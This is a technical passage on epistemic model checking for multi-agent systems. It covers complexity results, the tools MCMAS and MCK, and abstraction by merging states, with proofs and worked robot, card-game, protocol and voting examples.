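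The requirement that the robot go whenever it knows that d ≥ 3 also has K under a negation, and it too fails with perfect recall. After readings of 4 and then 2, the robot still knows that d ≥ 3, but under its protocol it waits. If the designer changes the protocol to use the remembered readings, the set of runs may change too, and the general rule no longer applies.

### Labelling the states of a finite model

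If an agent's knowledge depends only on its current local state and the model is finite, a checker can work out by labelling where a formula is true. It starts with the atomic facts and moves outwards through the formula, computing for each part the set of states where that part is true. Lomuscio and Penczek give the procedure for CTLK. For Kᵢφ it has four steps:

1. Compute the reachable states, by starting from the initial states and adding successors until nothing new appears.
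2. Find the reachable states where φ is false.
3. Mark every reachable state in which agent i has the same local state as in one of these.
4. Label the unmarked reachable states with Kᵢφ.

For K(d ≥ 3), the second step finds the 11 states with a distance of 0, 1 or 2. Their readings are "none", 0, 1, 2 and 3. The third step marks all 10 + 2 + 3 + 3 + 3 = 21 states with these readings. That leaves 17 of the 38 reachable states, the same 17 as in the original table of the robot's knowledge.

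A checker that skipped the first step would treat all 110 combinations of a distance with a reading or "none" as possible. Every reading would then be compatible with every distance, so the robot would appear to know nothing about the obstacle.

Group knowledge needs only small changes. For "everyone knows", the checker marks a state if at least one member cannot tell it apart from a state where φ is false. For distributed knowledge, it marks the state only if no member can tell the two apart. For common knowledge, it repeats the "everyone knows" step from all the states marked so far until it marks no new ones.

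Instead of listing states one by one, a checker can encode each state as a string of bits, for example four for the distance and four for the reading, and represent a set of states as a Boolean function that is true only for the strings of states in the set. Lomuscio and Penczek store these functions as ordered binary decision diagrams, graphs in which each internal node branches on the value of one bit. For a fixed order of the bits, each function has exactly one reduced diagram, so two sets are equal if their reduced diagrams are the same.

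### How the cost grows

With current observation only, checking CTLK takes polynomial time if the input lists every state. Belardinelli and colleagues cite Lomuscio and Raimondi (2006) for the exact result that the problem is P-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems solvable in polynomial time. If the input is instead a compact description, such as a program with variables, the problem is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. All known algorithms for such problems can take exponential time. The labelling procedure takes no longer per state, but twenty on/off variables describe about a million states, and the classification now measures difficulty relative to the length of the description.

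A clock makes checking harder even when the input lists every state. To decide what an agent with a clock knows at time m, the checker needs the set of states the system could be in at time m, and a model with n states has up to 2ⁿ such sets. *The Complexity of Epistemic Model Checking* (Huang and van der Meyden, 2011) shows that checking CTLK with a clock is PSPACE-complete. The problem is easier if the only temporal operators are EX, EF, AX and AG. A polynomial-time algorithm can then solve it, provided it can call a solver for problems such as Boolean satisfiability. This fragment contains many of the requirements discussed so far, including AG(go → K(d ≥ 3)) and the ignorance requirements.

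With perfect recall, the number of local states has no upper limit, as *Complete Axiomatizations for Reasoning About Knowledge and Time* points out, because the agent's history keeps growing. For a single agent, it is enough to keep a finite summary of that history, namely the set of states that are still possible given everything the agent has observed. In the running example, the ten distances have 1,023 non-empty subsets, but only 26 can ever be the robot's set of possible distances. An engineer could give the robot the same knowledge of the distance as perfect recall by adding two memory cells, one for its lowest reading so far and one for its highest. The model would still be finite, and the labelling procedure would work on it.

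Nested knowledge is much more expensive. To decide what the first robot knows about the second robot's knowledge, the checker has to track which sets of distances the second robot might have in mind, so it needs sets of sets. Each further level of nesting can add another exponential. Engelhardt and colleagues give the bound that van der Meyden and Shilov proved in 1999 for systems with perfect recall. The memory required is polynomial in f(k, m), where k is the nesting depth, m is proportional to the size of the system, and

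f(0, m) = m, f(k + 1, m) = 2^f(k, m).

For m = 10, this gives 1,024 at depth 1 and a 309-digit number at depth 2. For two or more agents there is a similar lower bound, so no algorithm can avoid this growth in general, and the problem is called nonelementary.

### Where checking becomes impossible

Van der Meyden and Shilov's results use linear time, in which a formula describes a single run and a system satisfies the formula if all its runs do. Checking is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm gives the right answer in every case, when there are at least two agents, they have perfect recall, and formulas can use both the common knowledge operator and the operator "until". Removing any one of these four conditions makes checking decidable, as does restricting how the agents communicate.

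| Change | Result for finite systems |
|---|---|
| no common knowledge operator | decidable, but nonelementary |
| "next" as the only temporal operator | PSPACE-complete |
| only one agent | PSPACE-complete |
| all communication by synchronous broadcast to everyone | PSPACE-complete |
| clock or current observation instead of perfect recall | PSPACE-complete |

Removing "until" helps because each remaining formula concerns only a fixed number of steps. A formula with three nested "next" operators, for example, concerns only the first three steps of a run. Agents with perfect recall always know the time, so the checker has to compare only histories of at most that length, and there are finitely many of those. But "always" is defined through "until", so without "until" a designer cannot express any requirement that should hold throughout a run.

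Branching time follows the same pattern. Belardinelli and colleagues report that CTLK with perfect recall is undecidable with common knowledge, and decidable but nonelementary without it. *Revisiting satisfiability and model-checking for CTLK with synchrony and perfect recall* (2008) gives an algorithm for the decidable case. *Undecidable Cases of Model Checking Probabilistic Temporal-Epistemic Logic* (van der Meyden and Patra, 2016) shows that adding probability makes model checking undecidable in some cases, even with just a clock.

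The PSPACE results are less favorable than they look, because the difficulty can come from the size of the model, which is the part that gets large. Checking linear-time formulas without K is also PSPACE-complete, but mainly because of the length of the formula, which is usually short. For a fixed formula, the time is linear in the size of the model. Engelhardt and colleagues show that with K and perfect recall, there is a fixed formula about a single agent for which checking is PSPACE-hard in the size of the model.

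Some restrictions make checking much easier. Cohen and Lomuscio, in *Non-elementary speed up for model checking synchronous perfect recall*, study formulas about knowledge and the past. Checking takes time at most polynomial in the size of the system for positive specifications and at most exponential for negative ones, however deeply the knowledge operators are nested. *Runtime Verification* (2026) mentions a later analysis in which the complexity depends on how often the knowledge operators alternate. Belardinelli and colleagues limit the agent's memory to a fixed number of past observations, and checking a compactly described system is then PSPACE-complete, as it is without memory. A short memory is also enough to expose some leaks, since the robot needs to remember only one earlier reading to identify distance 3.

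All of these results assume a finite underlying system. A program with two counters that can grow without limit can carry out any computation, so a checker that could always decide whether such a program satisfies AG ¬halted would solve the halting problem. Model checking infinite-state systems is therefore undecidable in general, even without K. Perfect recall leads to the same difficulty. Engelhardt and colleagues prove that checking a finite system with perfect recall amounts to checking an infinite system with current observation only. Their algorithms work when a finite system can replace the infinite one. Merging states is a more general way to look for such a replacement.

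### MCMAS and MCK

MCMAS, an open-source tool from the SAIL research group at Imperial College London, is one of two model checkers for knowledge that recur throughout this literature. It takes a program that describes an interpreted system and checks it against formulas in CTLK or in a logic of what agents can bring about. It uses decision diagrams and can return counterexamples. Lomuscio and Penczek put its practical limit at around 10¹² reachable states, depending on the example.

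In MCMAS, an agent's knowledge depends only on its current local state, so an engineer who wants the agent to remember something has to add it to the agent's variables. Belardinelli and colleagues built an extension that adds a window of past observations. The group also offers MCMAS-P, which SAIL's *Verifying Unbounded and Open Systems* describes as an experimental checker for systems with an unbounded number of agents.

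MCK, first released in 2003, supports all three memory assumptions as well as asynchronous perfect recall. It can list states explicitly, use decision diagrams, or search for counterexamples up to a fixed length. It does not support every combination of memory assumption and temporal operators. In the version that Gammie and van der Meyden describe, formulas with perfect recall could use only the temporal operator "next", which avoids the undecidable cases but rules out AG.

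At least one version of MCK handles perfect recall for several agents, although Belardinelli and colleagues also write that it does so for only one. In *Optimizing Epistemic Model Checking using Conditional Independence*, van der Meyden (2016) uses it on the dining cryptographers and other examples with several agents. His method makes a copy of each variable for each time step, traces which copies depend on which, and removes those that cannot affect the formula. This made some checks up to four orders of magnitude faster.

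Both tools are still available, though neither shows many signs of recent development. SAIL's *Software* says the group is actively maintaining MCMAS, but the latest public release is 1.3.0, and according to SAIL the program's graphical interface needs Java 7, which dates from 2011. The 2014 MCK manual calls MCK a prototype. UNSW's *Model Checking Knowledge* describes it as a testbed and offers a version that runs in a web browser.

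Researchers still use MCK. Alpturer, Huang and van der Meyden (2025), in *Model Checking and Synthesis for Optimal Use of Knowledge in Consensus Protocols*, apply it to processors that must agree on a value even though some may fail. In theory, such processors can decide earliest if they pass on and remember everything, but their local states then grow quickly, in some settings exponentially. Practical protocols remember less, for instance only the values seen so far and the number of processors heard from in the last round. Alpturer and colleagues used MCK to test whether processors decide as soon as their limited memory allows. Several published protocols waited longer than necessary, and MCK could construct faster ones automatically, but only for small numbers of processors.

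## Why merging states preserves requirements that an agent know something

If a system has too many states for a model checker, an engineer can merge some of them and check the smaller system instead. If the smaller system meets a requirement that an agent know something, the original does too, provided that the engineer merged each agent's local states separately. This is because merging states in this way can take knowledge away from an agent but cannot add any.

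### Merging states when formulas do not mention knowledge

The method extends one that Clarke, Grumberg and Long described in *Model Checking and Abstraction* (1994) for temporal formulas without K. An engineer divides the states of the original, "concrete" system into classes, and each class becomes one state of a smaller, "abstract" system. An abstract state keeps the atomic facts on which all its members agree. The abstract system can step from one class to another if some member of the first can step to some member of the second, which is why the method is called existential abstraction. Clarke and colleagues built the abstract system directly from a program, without constructing the concrete one, and tried the method on examples including a pipelined arithmetic circuit.

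Replacing each state in any concrete run with its class gives a run of the abstract system. So if a formula of the form "on all paths" is true of the abstract system, it is also true of the concrete one.

The converse fails because an abstract run can join pieces of different concrete runs. Suppose an engineer merges the robot's distances into "near" (0 to 2) and "far" (3 to 9), and its readings into "low" (0 to 3), "middle" (4 to 6) and "top" (7 to 9). In the concrete system, a robot that gets a low reading will never get a top one, because the obstacle is at distance 4 or closer and the sensor errs by at most 1. But an obstacle at 4 can produce the readings 3 and then 4, and an obstacle at 6 can produce 6 and then 7. Both distances are "far" and the readings 4 and 6 are both "middle", so the abstract system has a run in which the reading goes from low to middle to top. The formula AG(low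 → AG ¬top) is therefore true of the concrete system but false of the abstract one.

Formulas about "some path" do not carry over either, since the abstract system has a path from a low reading to a top one and the concrete system has none. In *Abstractions and Reductions in Model Checking*, Grumberg calls preservation weak if truth carries over only from the abstract system to the concrete one, and strong if it carries over in both directions. Existential abstraction gives weak preservation, and exact reductions need stronger conditions.

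### Merging each agent's local states and actions

Merging global states does not determine which abstract states an agent can tell apart. In *Abstractions of Multi-Agent Systems* (2007), Enea and Dima used three truth values to prove preservation results for the temporal logic of knowledge. Cohen and colleagues object that this and another earlier approach simplify a graph with one indistinguishability relation per agent. This produces a smaller graph, but not a smaller multi-agent system that an engineer could give to a model checker.

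Their own method merges the local states and the actions of each agent separately. If [l] is the class of a local state l and [a] the class of an action a, the abstract system, called the quotient, has these parts:

- The local states and actions of each agent are its classes [l] and [a].
- An agent's protocol permits [a] in [l] if the concrete protocol permits some action in [a] in some local state in [l].
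- An agent's update rule allows a move from [l] to [l′] under a combination of action classes if the concrete rule allows such a move for some members of these classes.
- The initial states are the classes of the concrete initial states, where the class [g] of a global state g is the tuple of its agents' classes.
- The labels are those atomic facts that never differ between two global states of the same class.

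The quotient is again an interpreted system, so K keeps its usual truth condition, with abstract local states in place of concrete ones.

An atomic fact that is true in some states of a class and false in others does not survive, so formulas that mention it cannot be checked on the quotient. With the distances merged into near and far, "d ≥ 3" survives, but "d ≥ 4" does not. The definition also counts unreachable states. "The reading differs from d by at most 1" is true whenever the robot has a reading, but it does not survive if the readings 4 to 9 form one class, because the class that combines far distances with these readings also contains the unreachable state with distance 9 and reading 4.

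In the running example, the environment's local state is the distance, and its actions are the sensor's ten possible emissions. The engineer merges the distances into near and far, and both the readings and the emissions into low (0 to 3) and high (4 to 9). "None", *wait* and *go* stay separate. An obstacle at 0, 1 or 2 produces readings of at most 3, so in the quotient only low emissions are possible when the obstacle is near. Low and high emissions are both possible when it is far, since an obstacle at 3 can produce a 3 or a 4. The quotient has five reachable states.

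| Distance | Reading | Reachable concrete states | Robot goes | K(d ≥ 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| near | none | 3 | no | false |
| far | none | 7 | no | false |
| near | low | 8 | no | false |
| far | low | 3 | no | false |
| far | high | 17 | yes | true |

The robot goes only if its reading is high, and in the quotient's only reachable state with a high reading, the obstacle is far. So AG(go → K(d ≥ 3)) holds in the quotient, and by the preservation theorem proved below, it also holds for the 38-state robot.

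Merging would produce the same five states even if distances and readings had no upper limit. The robot would then have infinitely many reachable states, so no checker could list them all, but the theorem does not require the concrete system to be finite.

Suppose the engineer keeps all ten distances and merges only the readings and emissions. With a reading of 9, the concrete robot knows that d ≥ 8. In the merged system its reading is "high", which is compatible with every distance from 3 to 9, so it knows only that d ≥ 3. The merged local state covers all the situations the concrete robot has to consider, as well as others, so the concrete robot knows everything the merged robot knows. Losing memory removes knowledge for the same reason.

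### The four conditions for a simulation

Cohen and colleagues prove their result through a simulation, a relation that matches concrete global states with abstract ones. It has to meet four conditions:

- *Initial states*: every concrete initial state matches some abstract initial state.
- *Labels*: matching states agree on all surviving atomic facts.
- *Steps*: if g matches g′ and g can step to s, then g′ can step to some s′ that matches s.
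- *Indistinguishability*: if g matches g′ and agent i cannot tell g from s, then there is some s′ that matches s and that agent i cannot tell from g′.

The conditions on initial states, labels and steps are the standard ones for temporal formulas, but they are not enough to preserve formulas about knowledge. Suppose an engineer adds a variable to the robot's abstract local state that shows whether the obstacle is near or far. The variable does not affect any action, so every concrete run still has a counterpart with the same labels. But the abstract robot now always knows whether the obstacle is far, so AG(d ≥ 3 → K(d ≥ 3)) is true in the abstract system but false in the concrete one. The condition on indistinguishability excludes this abstract system because the concrete robot, with a reading of 3, cannot tell whether the obstacle is at 2 or at 4, but the added variable differs between the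 two abstract counterparts.

The quotient meets all four conditions when we match each concrete state g with its class [g]. The conditions on initial states and labels follow directly from the definition of the quotient.

Suppose that g can step to s. Then there is a joint action that every agent's protocol permits in g and under which every agent's update rule allows its move to s. The quotient's protocols permit the corresponding action classes, and its update rules allow the corresponding moves, so [g] can step to [s]. Repeating this along a run shows that the class of every reachable concrete state is reachable in the quotient.

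Merging states preserves indistinguishability. If agent i cannot tell g from s, then both states are reachable and agent i has the same local state in both. Equal local states belong to the same class, and [g] and [s] are both reachable, so agent i cannot tell [g] from [s].

### Proof of the preservation theorem

The theorem covers ACTLK formulas, in which K never appears under a negation. If such a formula uses only atomic facts that the abstraction keeps, and it holds in the quotient, then it also holds in the concrete system.

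The proof shows that, for every reachable concrete state g, any formula true at [g] is also true at g. It starts with atomic facts and moves to longer formulas, assuming at each stage that this holds for all shorter ones.

The claim holds for atomic facts and their negations because each has the same truth value at g and [g]. If φ ∧ ψ is true at [g], both parts are true there and hence also at g. If φ ∨ ψ is true at [g], at least one part is true there and hence also at g.

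For AX φ, take any state s to which g can step. Then [g] can step to [s], so φ is true at [s] and therefore at s. The argument for "until" and "releases" is the same, except that we map a whole path into the quotient instead of one step.

For knowledge, suppose that Kᵢφ is true at [g].

1. Take any reachable concrete state s that agent i cannot tell from g.
2. By the condition on indistinguishability, agent i cannot tell [s] from [g].
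3. Since Kᵢφ is true at [g], φ is true at [s].
4. Since φ is shorter than Kᵢφ, the claim already covers it, so φ is true at s.
5. This works for every such s, so Kᵢφ is true at g.

If g is a concrete initial state, then [g] is an initial state of the quotient, so a formula true at all abstract initial states is true at all concrete ones, which proves the theorem.

The formula φ may itself contain K, so the theorem covers nested knowledge such as KᵢKⱼφ. The argument also extends to group knowledge, although ACTLK as Cohen and colleagues define it has no operators for this. It covers distributed knowledge because, if no member of a group can tell g from s, none can tell [g] from [s]. It covers common knowledge because a chain of states, each of which some member cannot tell from the next, becomes a chain of the same kind in the quotient.

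Additional reachable states in the quotient do not invalidate the proof, because it only maps concrete states into the quotient. It cannot map abstract states back to concrete ones, because if Kᵢφ is false at [g], the abstract state where φ fails may have no counterpart in the concrete system. The proof therefore does not cover requirements that an agent not know something.

### What a failed check means

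The engineer must choose classes for the actions as carefully as for the local states. Suppose the distances are still grouped into near and far and the readings into low and high, but all ten emissions become a single action, *emit*. The environment may take this action at any distance, and the robot's update rule allows a high reading after it, because a concrete emission of 7 leads to a reading of 7. The quotient merges protocols and update rules separately, so the emission that the environment permits need not be the one that produces the reading. The robot can therefore get a high reading when the obstacle is near.

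This gives a sixth reachable state, with the obstacle near and the reading high. It is spurious, since an obstacle at distance 2 or less never produces a reading above 3. But "go" is true in this state, so both AG(go → d ≥ 3) and AG(go → K(d ≥ 3)) are false in the new quotient.

The failed check does not show whether the concrete robot is sound. This robot meets both requirements, but a faulty one can fail the same check. The robot whose threshold an engineer lowered to 3 is faulty, because it can go with the obstacle at 2. If the engineer merges its readings and emissions into 0 to 2 and 3 to 9, a near obstacle can produce a high reading, because the sensor can emit a 3 at distance 2. The quotient again has six reachable states, with the same steps, labels and indistinguishable states as the quotient with the single action *emit*. So a sound robot and a faulty one can lead to the same abstract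 system, apart from the names of the actions, and no check of that system can distinguish them.

### A card game with too many deals

Cohen and colleagues illustrate the method with a game for two players, A and B. The deck has red and black cards, each colour numbered from 1 to 10. Each player gets nine cards, and two are left out. In each of nine rounds, both players play a card. A red card beats any black card, and between two cards of the same colour the higher number wins. Whoever wins more rounds wins the game. The players see their own hands and remember every move, and a third agent keeps the score.

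One requirement for this game is

onlyred_B → K_B(AF win_B ∧ K_A AF win_B).

It means that if B has only red cards at the start, B knows that B will win and that A knows this. There are about 9 million possible deals and about 3·10¹⁸ reachable states, too many even for a checker that uses decision diagrams.

The requirement does not depend on the numbers on the cards, so the abstraction reduces each card to its colour, in the players' hands and in their actions. It also drops the players' memory of past moves. A deal now consists of the number of red cards in each hand. The two players together hold eight, nine or ten of the red cards, which leaves 28 possible deals.

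The requirement is true in the abstract game. If B has nine red cards, A has at most one, so B wins at least eight rounds. A can see that it has at most one red card, and at most two are out of the game, so A knows that B has at least seven. A's red card can beat at most one of them, so A knows that B will win at least six rounds. B knows that A has at most one red card, and so knows that A can work this out. By the theorem, the requirement is also true in the concrete game.

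Cohen and colleagues say the abstract game has about 5 million reachable states. That figure must be too high, because under their definitions each of the three agents has only 55 abstract local states, which allows at most 55³ = 166,375 global states. They explain what a model checker would report for the abstract game but do not describe running one, and they call the example artificial. The example shows that the reduction can be enormous when a requirement ignores most of the detail in the system, but it is little evidence of how often this happens in practice.

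A different requirement fails in the same abstract game, as an anonymous reviewer of the paper noticed:

onlyred_B → AF K_B win_B.

Here, "win_B" means that the game is over and B has won, so the formula requires that B eventually know this. The formula is true of the concrete game because B remembers every card that either player has played, and so can work out the score after the last round.

In the abstract game, B's local state is only the colours of the cards left in its hand. The hand is empty at the end of every game, including games in which A had the red cards and won every round. B cannot tell from an empty hand whether it won, so K_B win_B is false at the end, even if B started with nine red cards and won.

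The check on the card game fails because the abstraction has removed the memory that B would need to rule out a game in which A wins all nine rounds. A can win all nine if the cards fall that way, so no spurious state is involved, and removing every spurious state from the abstract game would still give the wrong answer. With the single action *emit*, by contrast, the robot has to consider a situation that cannot occur.

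The abstraction would work if it reduced B's memory to the colours played instead of dropping it. B would then remember at least eight rounds in which it played a red card against a black one, which is enough for B to know that it won.

### Sending a value from an unlimited set

The other example in the paper is a generalisation of the sender S that has to get a bit to a receiver R over an unreliable channel. S now has a value d from some set D, which may be of any size, and the protocol is otherwise the same. The requirement, for every value d in D, is

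AG(val = d ∧ recack → K_S K_R(val = d)),

where "recack" means that S has received an acknowledgement.

The number of states grows with D, and if D is infinite, so is the system. To check the requirement for one value d₀, Cohen and colleagues merge all the other values into a single value, "not d₀". They do this in both agents' local states and actions, so sending any of the other values becomes the same action.

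The quotient is the protocol for sending a single bit, with d₀ and "not d₀" in place of 0 and 1. It has six reachable states, three for each value: R has not yet received the value, R has received it but S has no acknowledgement, or S has the acknowledgement too. Once S has an acknowledgement for d₀, its local state occurs in only one reachable state, and in that state R has received d₀. In every reachable state where R has received d₀, the value is d₀, so R knows the value. S therefore knows that R knows the value.

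Choosing any other value as d₀ would give the same quotient, up to the names of the two values. Checking the protocol once for a single bit therefore proves the requirement for all values in D, whatever the size of D. This is stronger than the reduction in the card game, because no checker, however powerful, could go through an infinite set of values or every possible set D.

Merging all the values into one would lose the facts "val = d", so the requirement could not be expressed on the quotient. Cohen and colleagues point out that earlier studies of this protocol usually checked only the order of events and could therefore ignore the data completely. The data cannot be ignored when the requirement is about knowledge of it.

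### Removing variables from voting models

Merging is easier to apply if the engineer can do it in the program that describes the system. Russo's thesis (2011) presents two tools for this, which take a program for the model checker MCMAS and automatically produce a smaller one. The first tool merges the values of a variable, and the second replaces groups of variables with a single new variable. The thesis proves that temporal formulas with K carry over from the abstract system to the concrete one.

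More recent work leaves knowledge out. Jamroga and Kim (2023), in *Practical Abstraction for Model Checking of Multi-Agent Systems*, describe each agent by a graph whose nodes are locations and whose edges carry conditions and assignments to variables. The user chooses variables to remove. For each location, an algorithm estimates which values these variables may have there, including too many rather than too few. It then replaces each edge that uses a removed variable with separate edges for the possible values. This produces a new set of agent graphs without constructing the global states. Jamroga and Kim prove that "on all paths" formulas that hold in the abstract system also hold in the original if they do not mention the removed variables.

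*Practical Abstractions for Model Checking Continuous-Time Multi-Agent Systems* (Kim, Jamroga and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to systems with clocks. Besides the usual conditions on initial states, labels and steps, its simulation requires matching states to have equal clock values. Formulas with time limits, such as "on all paths, within seven time units", are therefore also preserved.

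One test of the method used a simplified model of Estonian elections in which a coercer tells voters to abstain and punishes those who cannot show that they did. The property checked was that a voter can escape punishment only by abstaining. With four voters and three candidates, the original model had 79 million states and took 369 seconds to check. Removing the vote tally and the turnout count saved nothing. Also removing the way each person votes (by post, online or on paper) reduced the model to 1.3 million states and the checking time to 6 seconds. With five voters, the checker ran out of memory on the original model. Removing further variables for all voters but one allowed it to handle six voters with three candidates, or seven voters with one candidate.

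These theorems do not cover K, and the 2025 paper defines no indistinguishability relation. To express that a coercer learns someone's vote, Jamroga and Kim use a variable in which the coercer stores it. However, the coercer can know a vote that this variable does not record. If there is only one candidate and a person has voted but refuses to show the coercer any proof, the variable stays at 0. The coercer still knows the vote, because every reachable state compatible with what the coercer has seen contains the same vote.

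Extending the method to K would require specifying which locations, variables and clocks each agent can observe, and then proving the condition on indistinguishability. The proof looks straightforward when the abstraction only removes a variable, because two states that agree on everything an agent can observe still agree after the removal.

Jamroga and Kim let users replace several variables with a new one, but only if the old ones all belong to the same agent. An agent that can observe all of them learns nothing new from a value computed from them. If the new variable also depended on something hidden from the agent, it could reveal that information, as the near-or-far variable did for the robot. The 2025 definition does not include the single-agent restriction, so an epistemic version would have to add it. The method also lets users remove a variable at some locations and keep it at others.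 If these were another agent's locations, whether the variable is present could reveal where that agent is.

Kim (2024), in *Formal Methods For Analysis Of Secure, Reliable, And Verifiable Voting Schemes*, lists support for epistemic logics as future work. The thesis does check a form of knowledge for the voting protocol Prêt à Voter, by adding reversed transitions to the model so that a checker with only temporal operators can simulate the knowledge operator K. But Kim did not use variable removal for Prêt à Voter, because the system depends so heavily on its data that removing variables was unlikely to help much.

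## Why merging states can hide what an agent knows

The robot with the badge reader violates the requirement AG(¬K(b = 1) ∧ ¬K(b = 0)), because it knows the visitor bit b once the reader has copied it into the memory cell m. Suppose an engineer decides that the memory cell is irrelevant to driving and merges its three values (empty, 0 and 1) into one, leaving the distances, the readings and b unchanged. In the quotient, the robot's local state is just its reading, and every reading can occur both with b = 1 and with b = 0. The robot therefore never knows b there, and model checking will show that the requirement holds in the quotient, even though the concrete robot can store b in its memory and so violates it.

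This does not contradict the theorem about ACTLK formulas, because the requirement has K under a negation.

### Two causes of false ignorance

The answer is wrong because the engineer has merged local states that the robot can tell apart. When m = 1, the concrete robot can rule out b = 0. The merged local state also covers the case where m is empty, in which the robot cannot rule out b = 0. Spurious states do not cause the error, since every reachable state of this quotient corresponds to a reachable concrete state.

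Spurious states can produce the same wrong answer even if all of the robot's local states stay separate. The environment copies b using one of two actions, "write 0" and "write 1", and its protocol permits only the one that matches b. Suppose the engineer merges them into a single action, "write". Like the single action *emit*, it creates spurious states, here with b = 0 and m = 1, so a robot with m = 1 no longer knows that b = 1.

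| System | Robot's local state | Reachable states | Can the robot come to know b? |
|---|---|---|---|
| concrete | reading and memory cell | 132 | yes |
| memory values merged | reading | 76 | no |
| write actions merged | reading and memory cell | 188 | no |

Merging only the write actions makes the system larger, so it is not useful as an abstraction, but it shows that either cause alone is enough. If the engineer removed all the spurious states, the quotient with the single write action would give the right answer again.

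An engineer can still use a quotient to prove that an agent learns something, but cannot trust it to show that the agent does not. Suppose the engineer merges distances and readings but keeps m. Then K(b = 1) is true in the abstract states with m = 1. These correspond to reachable concrete states, so K(b = 1) is true there too, and the leak is real.

False ignorance also occurs without any visitor. The five-state quotient of the original robot, with near and far distances and low and high readings, satisfies AG ¬K(d < 3), which means that the robot never knows the obstacle is near. In this quotient, even a low reading is compatible with a far obstacle. But the concrete robot knows the obstacle is near whenever it reads 0 or 1, as it does in five of the eight concrete states merged into "near, low".

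### Allowing the answer "undefined"

In those eight states, the robot sometimes knows that d < 3 and sometimes does not. Neither "true" nor "false" is a correct answer for all of them, so an abstraction needs a third answer. A three-valued abstraction gets it by using two kinds of links between abstract states. For agent i and abstract states S and T:

- There is a *may link* from S to T if agent i cannot tell some reachable concrete state in S from some reachable concrete state in T.
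- There is a *must link* from S to T if, for every reachable concrete state in S, there is a reachable concrete state in T that agent i cannot tell from it.

The truth condition for knowledge then has three parts:

- Kᵢφ is true at S if φ is true at every T to which S has a may link.
- Kᵢφ is false at S if φ is false at some T to which S has a must link.
- Otherwise, Kᵢφ is undefined at S.

An atomic fact is undefined at S if it is true in some of the concrete states in S and false in others. Negation swaps true and false and leaves undefined unchanged. A conjunction is true if both parts are true, false if at least one is false, and undefined otherwise.

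Applied to the five-state quotient, these rules give the following answers.

| Distance | Reading | K(d ≥ 3) | K(d < 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| near | none | false | false |
| far | none | false | false |
| near | low | false | undefined |
| far | low | false | false |
| far | high | true | false |

"Far, low" has a must link to "near, low" because its concrete states have readings of 2 or 3, and both readings can also occur with the obstacle at distance 2. The link in the other direction is only a may link, because a robot that reads 0 can exclude every far distance. K(d ≥ 3) is therefore false at "far, low", while K(d < 3) is undefined at "near, low".

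The table also lets us prove a requirement that the ACTLK theorem could not. K(d ≥ 3) is false in every abstract state where the robot does not go, so AG(K(d ≥ 3) → go) is true of the 38-state robot. Together with AG(go → K(d ≥ 3)), this proves that the protocol implements the program "if K(d ≥ 3) then *go* else *wait*", and the proof requires checking only the five abstract states.

For the robot with the merged memory, states where b = 1 and the memory cell holds a reading have only may links to states where b = 0, because a concrete robot with m = 1 can rule out b = 0. So K(b = 1) and the ignorance requirement are both undefined in those states, although the requirement should be true. Before the first reading, the cell is always empty, so the links between states with b = 1 and states with b = 0 are must links, and the abstraction correctly makes K(b = 1) false.

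An engineer who cannot list the concrete states may not be able to work out the exact links. Adding may links and leaving out must links is safe, because it can only turn true or false answers into undefined ones. For example, with the single write action, the engineer may be unable to rule out the states with b = 0 and m = 1. A may link to these states without a must link makes K(b = 1) undefined, so the undefined answer guards against errors from spurious states as well as from merged local states.

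The drawback is that some laws of knowledge are no longer always true. At "near, low", the formula K(d < 3) → KK(d < 3) is undefined, although it is true in every state of every concrete system.

### Why both definite answers carry over

Dechesne, Orzan and Wang, in *Refinement of Kripke Models for Dynamics* (2008), prove that true and false answers both carry over to the concrete system. They work with graphs of states in which each agent has may links and must links. A relation that matches concrete states with abstract ones has to meet three conditions:

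- *Labels*: if g matches S and an atomic fact is true or false at S, it has the same value at g.
- *May links*: if g matches S and agent i cannot tell g from h, then S has a may link for agent i to some T that matches h.
- *Must links*: if g matches S and S has a must link for agent i to T, then agent i cannot tell g from some h that matches T.

The condition on may links is the indistinguishability condition of an ordinary simulation. The condition on must links is new and works in the opposite direction, from the abstract system to the concrete one.

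If Kᵢφ is true at S, it is true at any concrete state g that matches S. The argument is the same as in the ACTLK theorem, with may links in place of indistinguishability in the quotient.

In the new case, Kᵢφ is false at S, so φ is false at some T to which S has a must link. By the condition on must links, agent i cannot tell g from some h that matches T. Since φ is false at T, it is false at h, so Kᵢφ is false at g.

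The proof allows K anywhere in the formula, so it covers ignorance requirements, nested knowledge and combinations of the two. Dechesne and colleagues also prove a converse for graphs in which every state has finitely many links. If every formula with a true or false answer at S has the same answer at g, then some relation that meets the three conditions matches g with S. Therefore, no weaker conditions could guarantee the same result.

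Their full version also merges agents with similar roles. A merged agent has a may link wherever at least one of its members has one, and a must link only where all of them do. In their example, a television station negates each bit of a programme and broadcasts the result to everyone. Registered viewers know about the negation, and unregistered viewers do not. The abstraction merges all the registered viewers into one agent and all the unregistered viewers into another, and has six states however many viewers there are.

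Suppose the next bit is 0, so the station broadcasts a 1. Afterwards, every registered viewer should know that the bit is 0, and no unregistered viewer should. The registered agent's may links lead only to states where the bit is 0, which proves the knowledge requirement. For the ignorance requirement, the unregistered agent needs a must link to a state where the bit is 1. It has one because unregistered viewers cannot tell any of the concrete states apart.

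The broadcast also changes what the viewers know. Dechesne and colleagues model it as a public announcement, which removes all states where the announced fact is false. If the fact is undefined at an abstract state, the announcement keeps that state but removes the must links into it, since the state may turn out not to exist. True and false answers still carry over after any sequence of announcements.

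Dechesne and colleagues observe that models of knowledge are so densely linked that must links will survive merging often enough. The broadcast is a favourable case because the unregistered viewers have no relevant information. In the badge reader example, the must link from b = 1 to b = 0 is missing because the robot may have stored the secret. The method also produces a graph, not a multi-agent system that an engineer could give to a model checker. Dechesne and colleagues leave adapting the method to interpreted systems for future work.

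### Ordering local states by information

Belardinelli and Lomuscio, in *A Three-value Abstraction Technique for the Verification of Epistemic Properties* (2016), do work with interpreted systems. They find the links by comparing abstract local states, so an engineer does not have to examine the concrete states behind them. Each abstract local state is a set of concrete local states, and these sets may overlap. A smaller set carries more information, because it leaves fewer possibilities open. For agent i, the links are as follows:

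- S has a may link to T if the agent's information in S and in T can be combined, meaning that in some reachable abstract state it has at least as much information as in S and at least as much as in T.
- S has a must link to T if the agent has at most as much information in T as in S.

For example, suppose that "0 to 3" and "0 to 9" are both abstract readings, and that "0 to 3" occurs in some reachable state. May links run in both directions between states with these two readings, but must links run only from "0 to 3" to "0 to 9".

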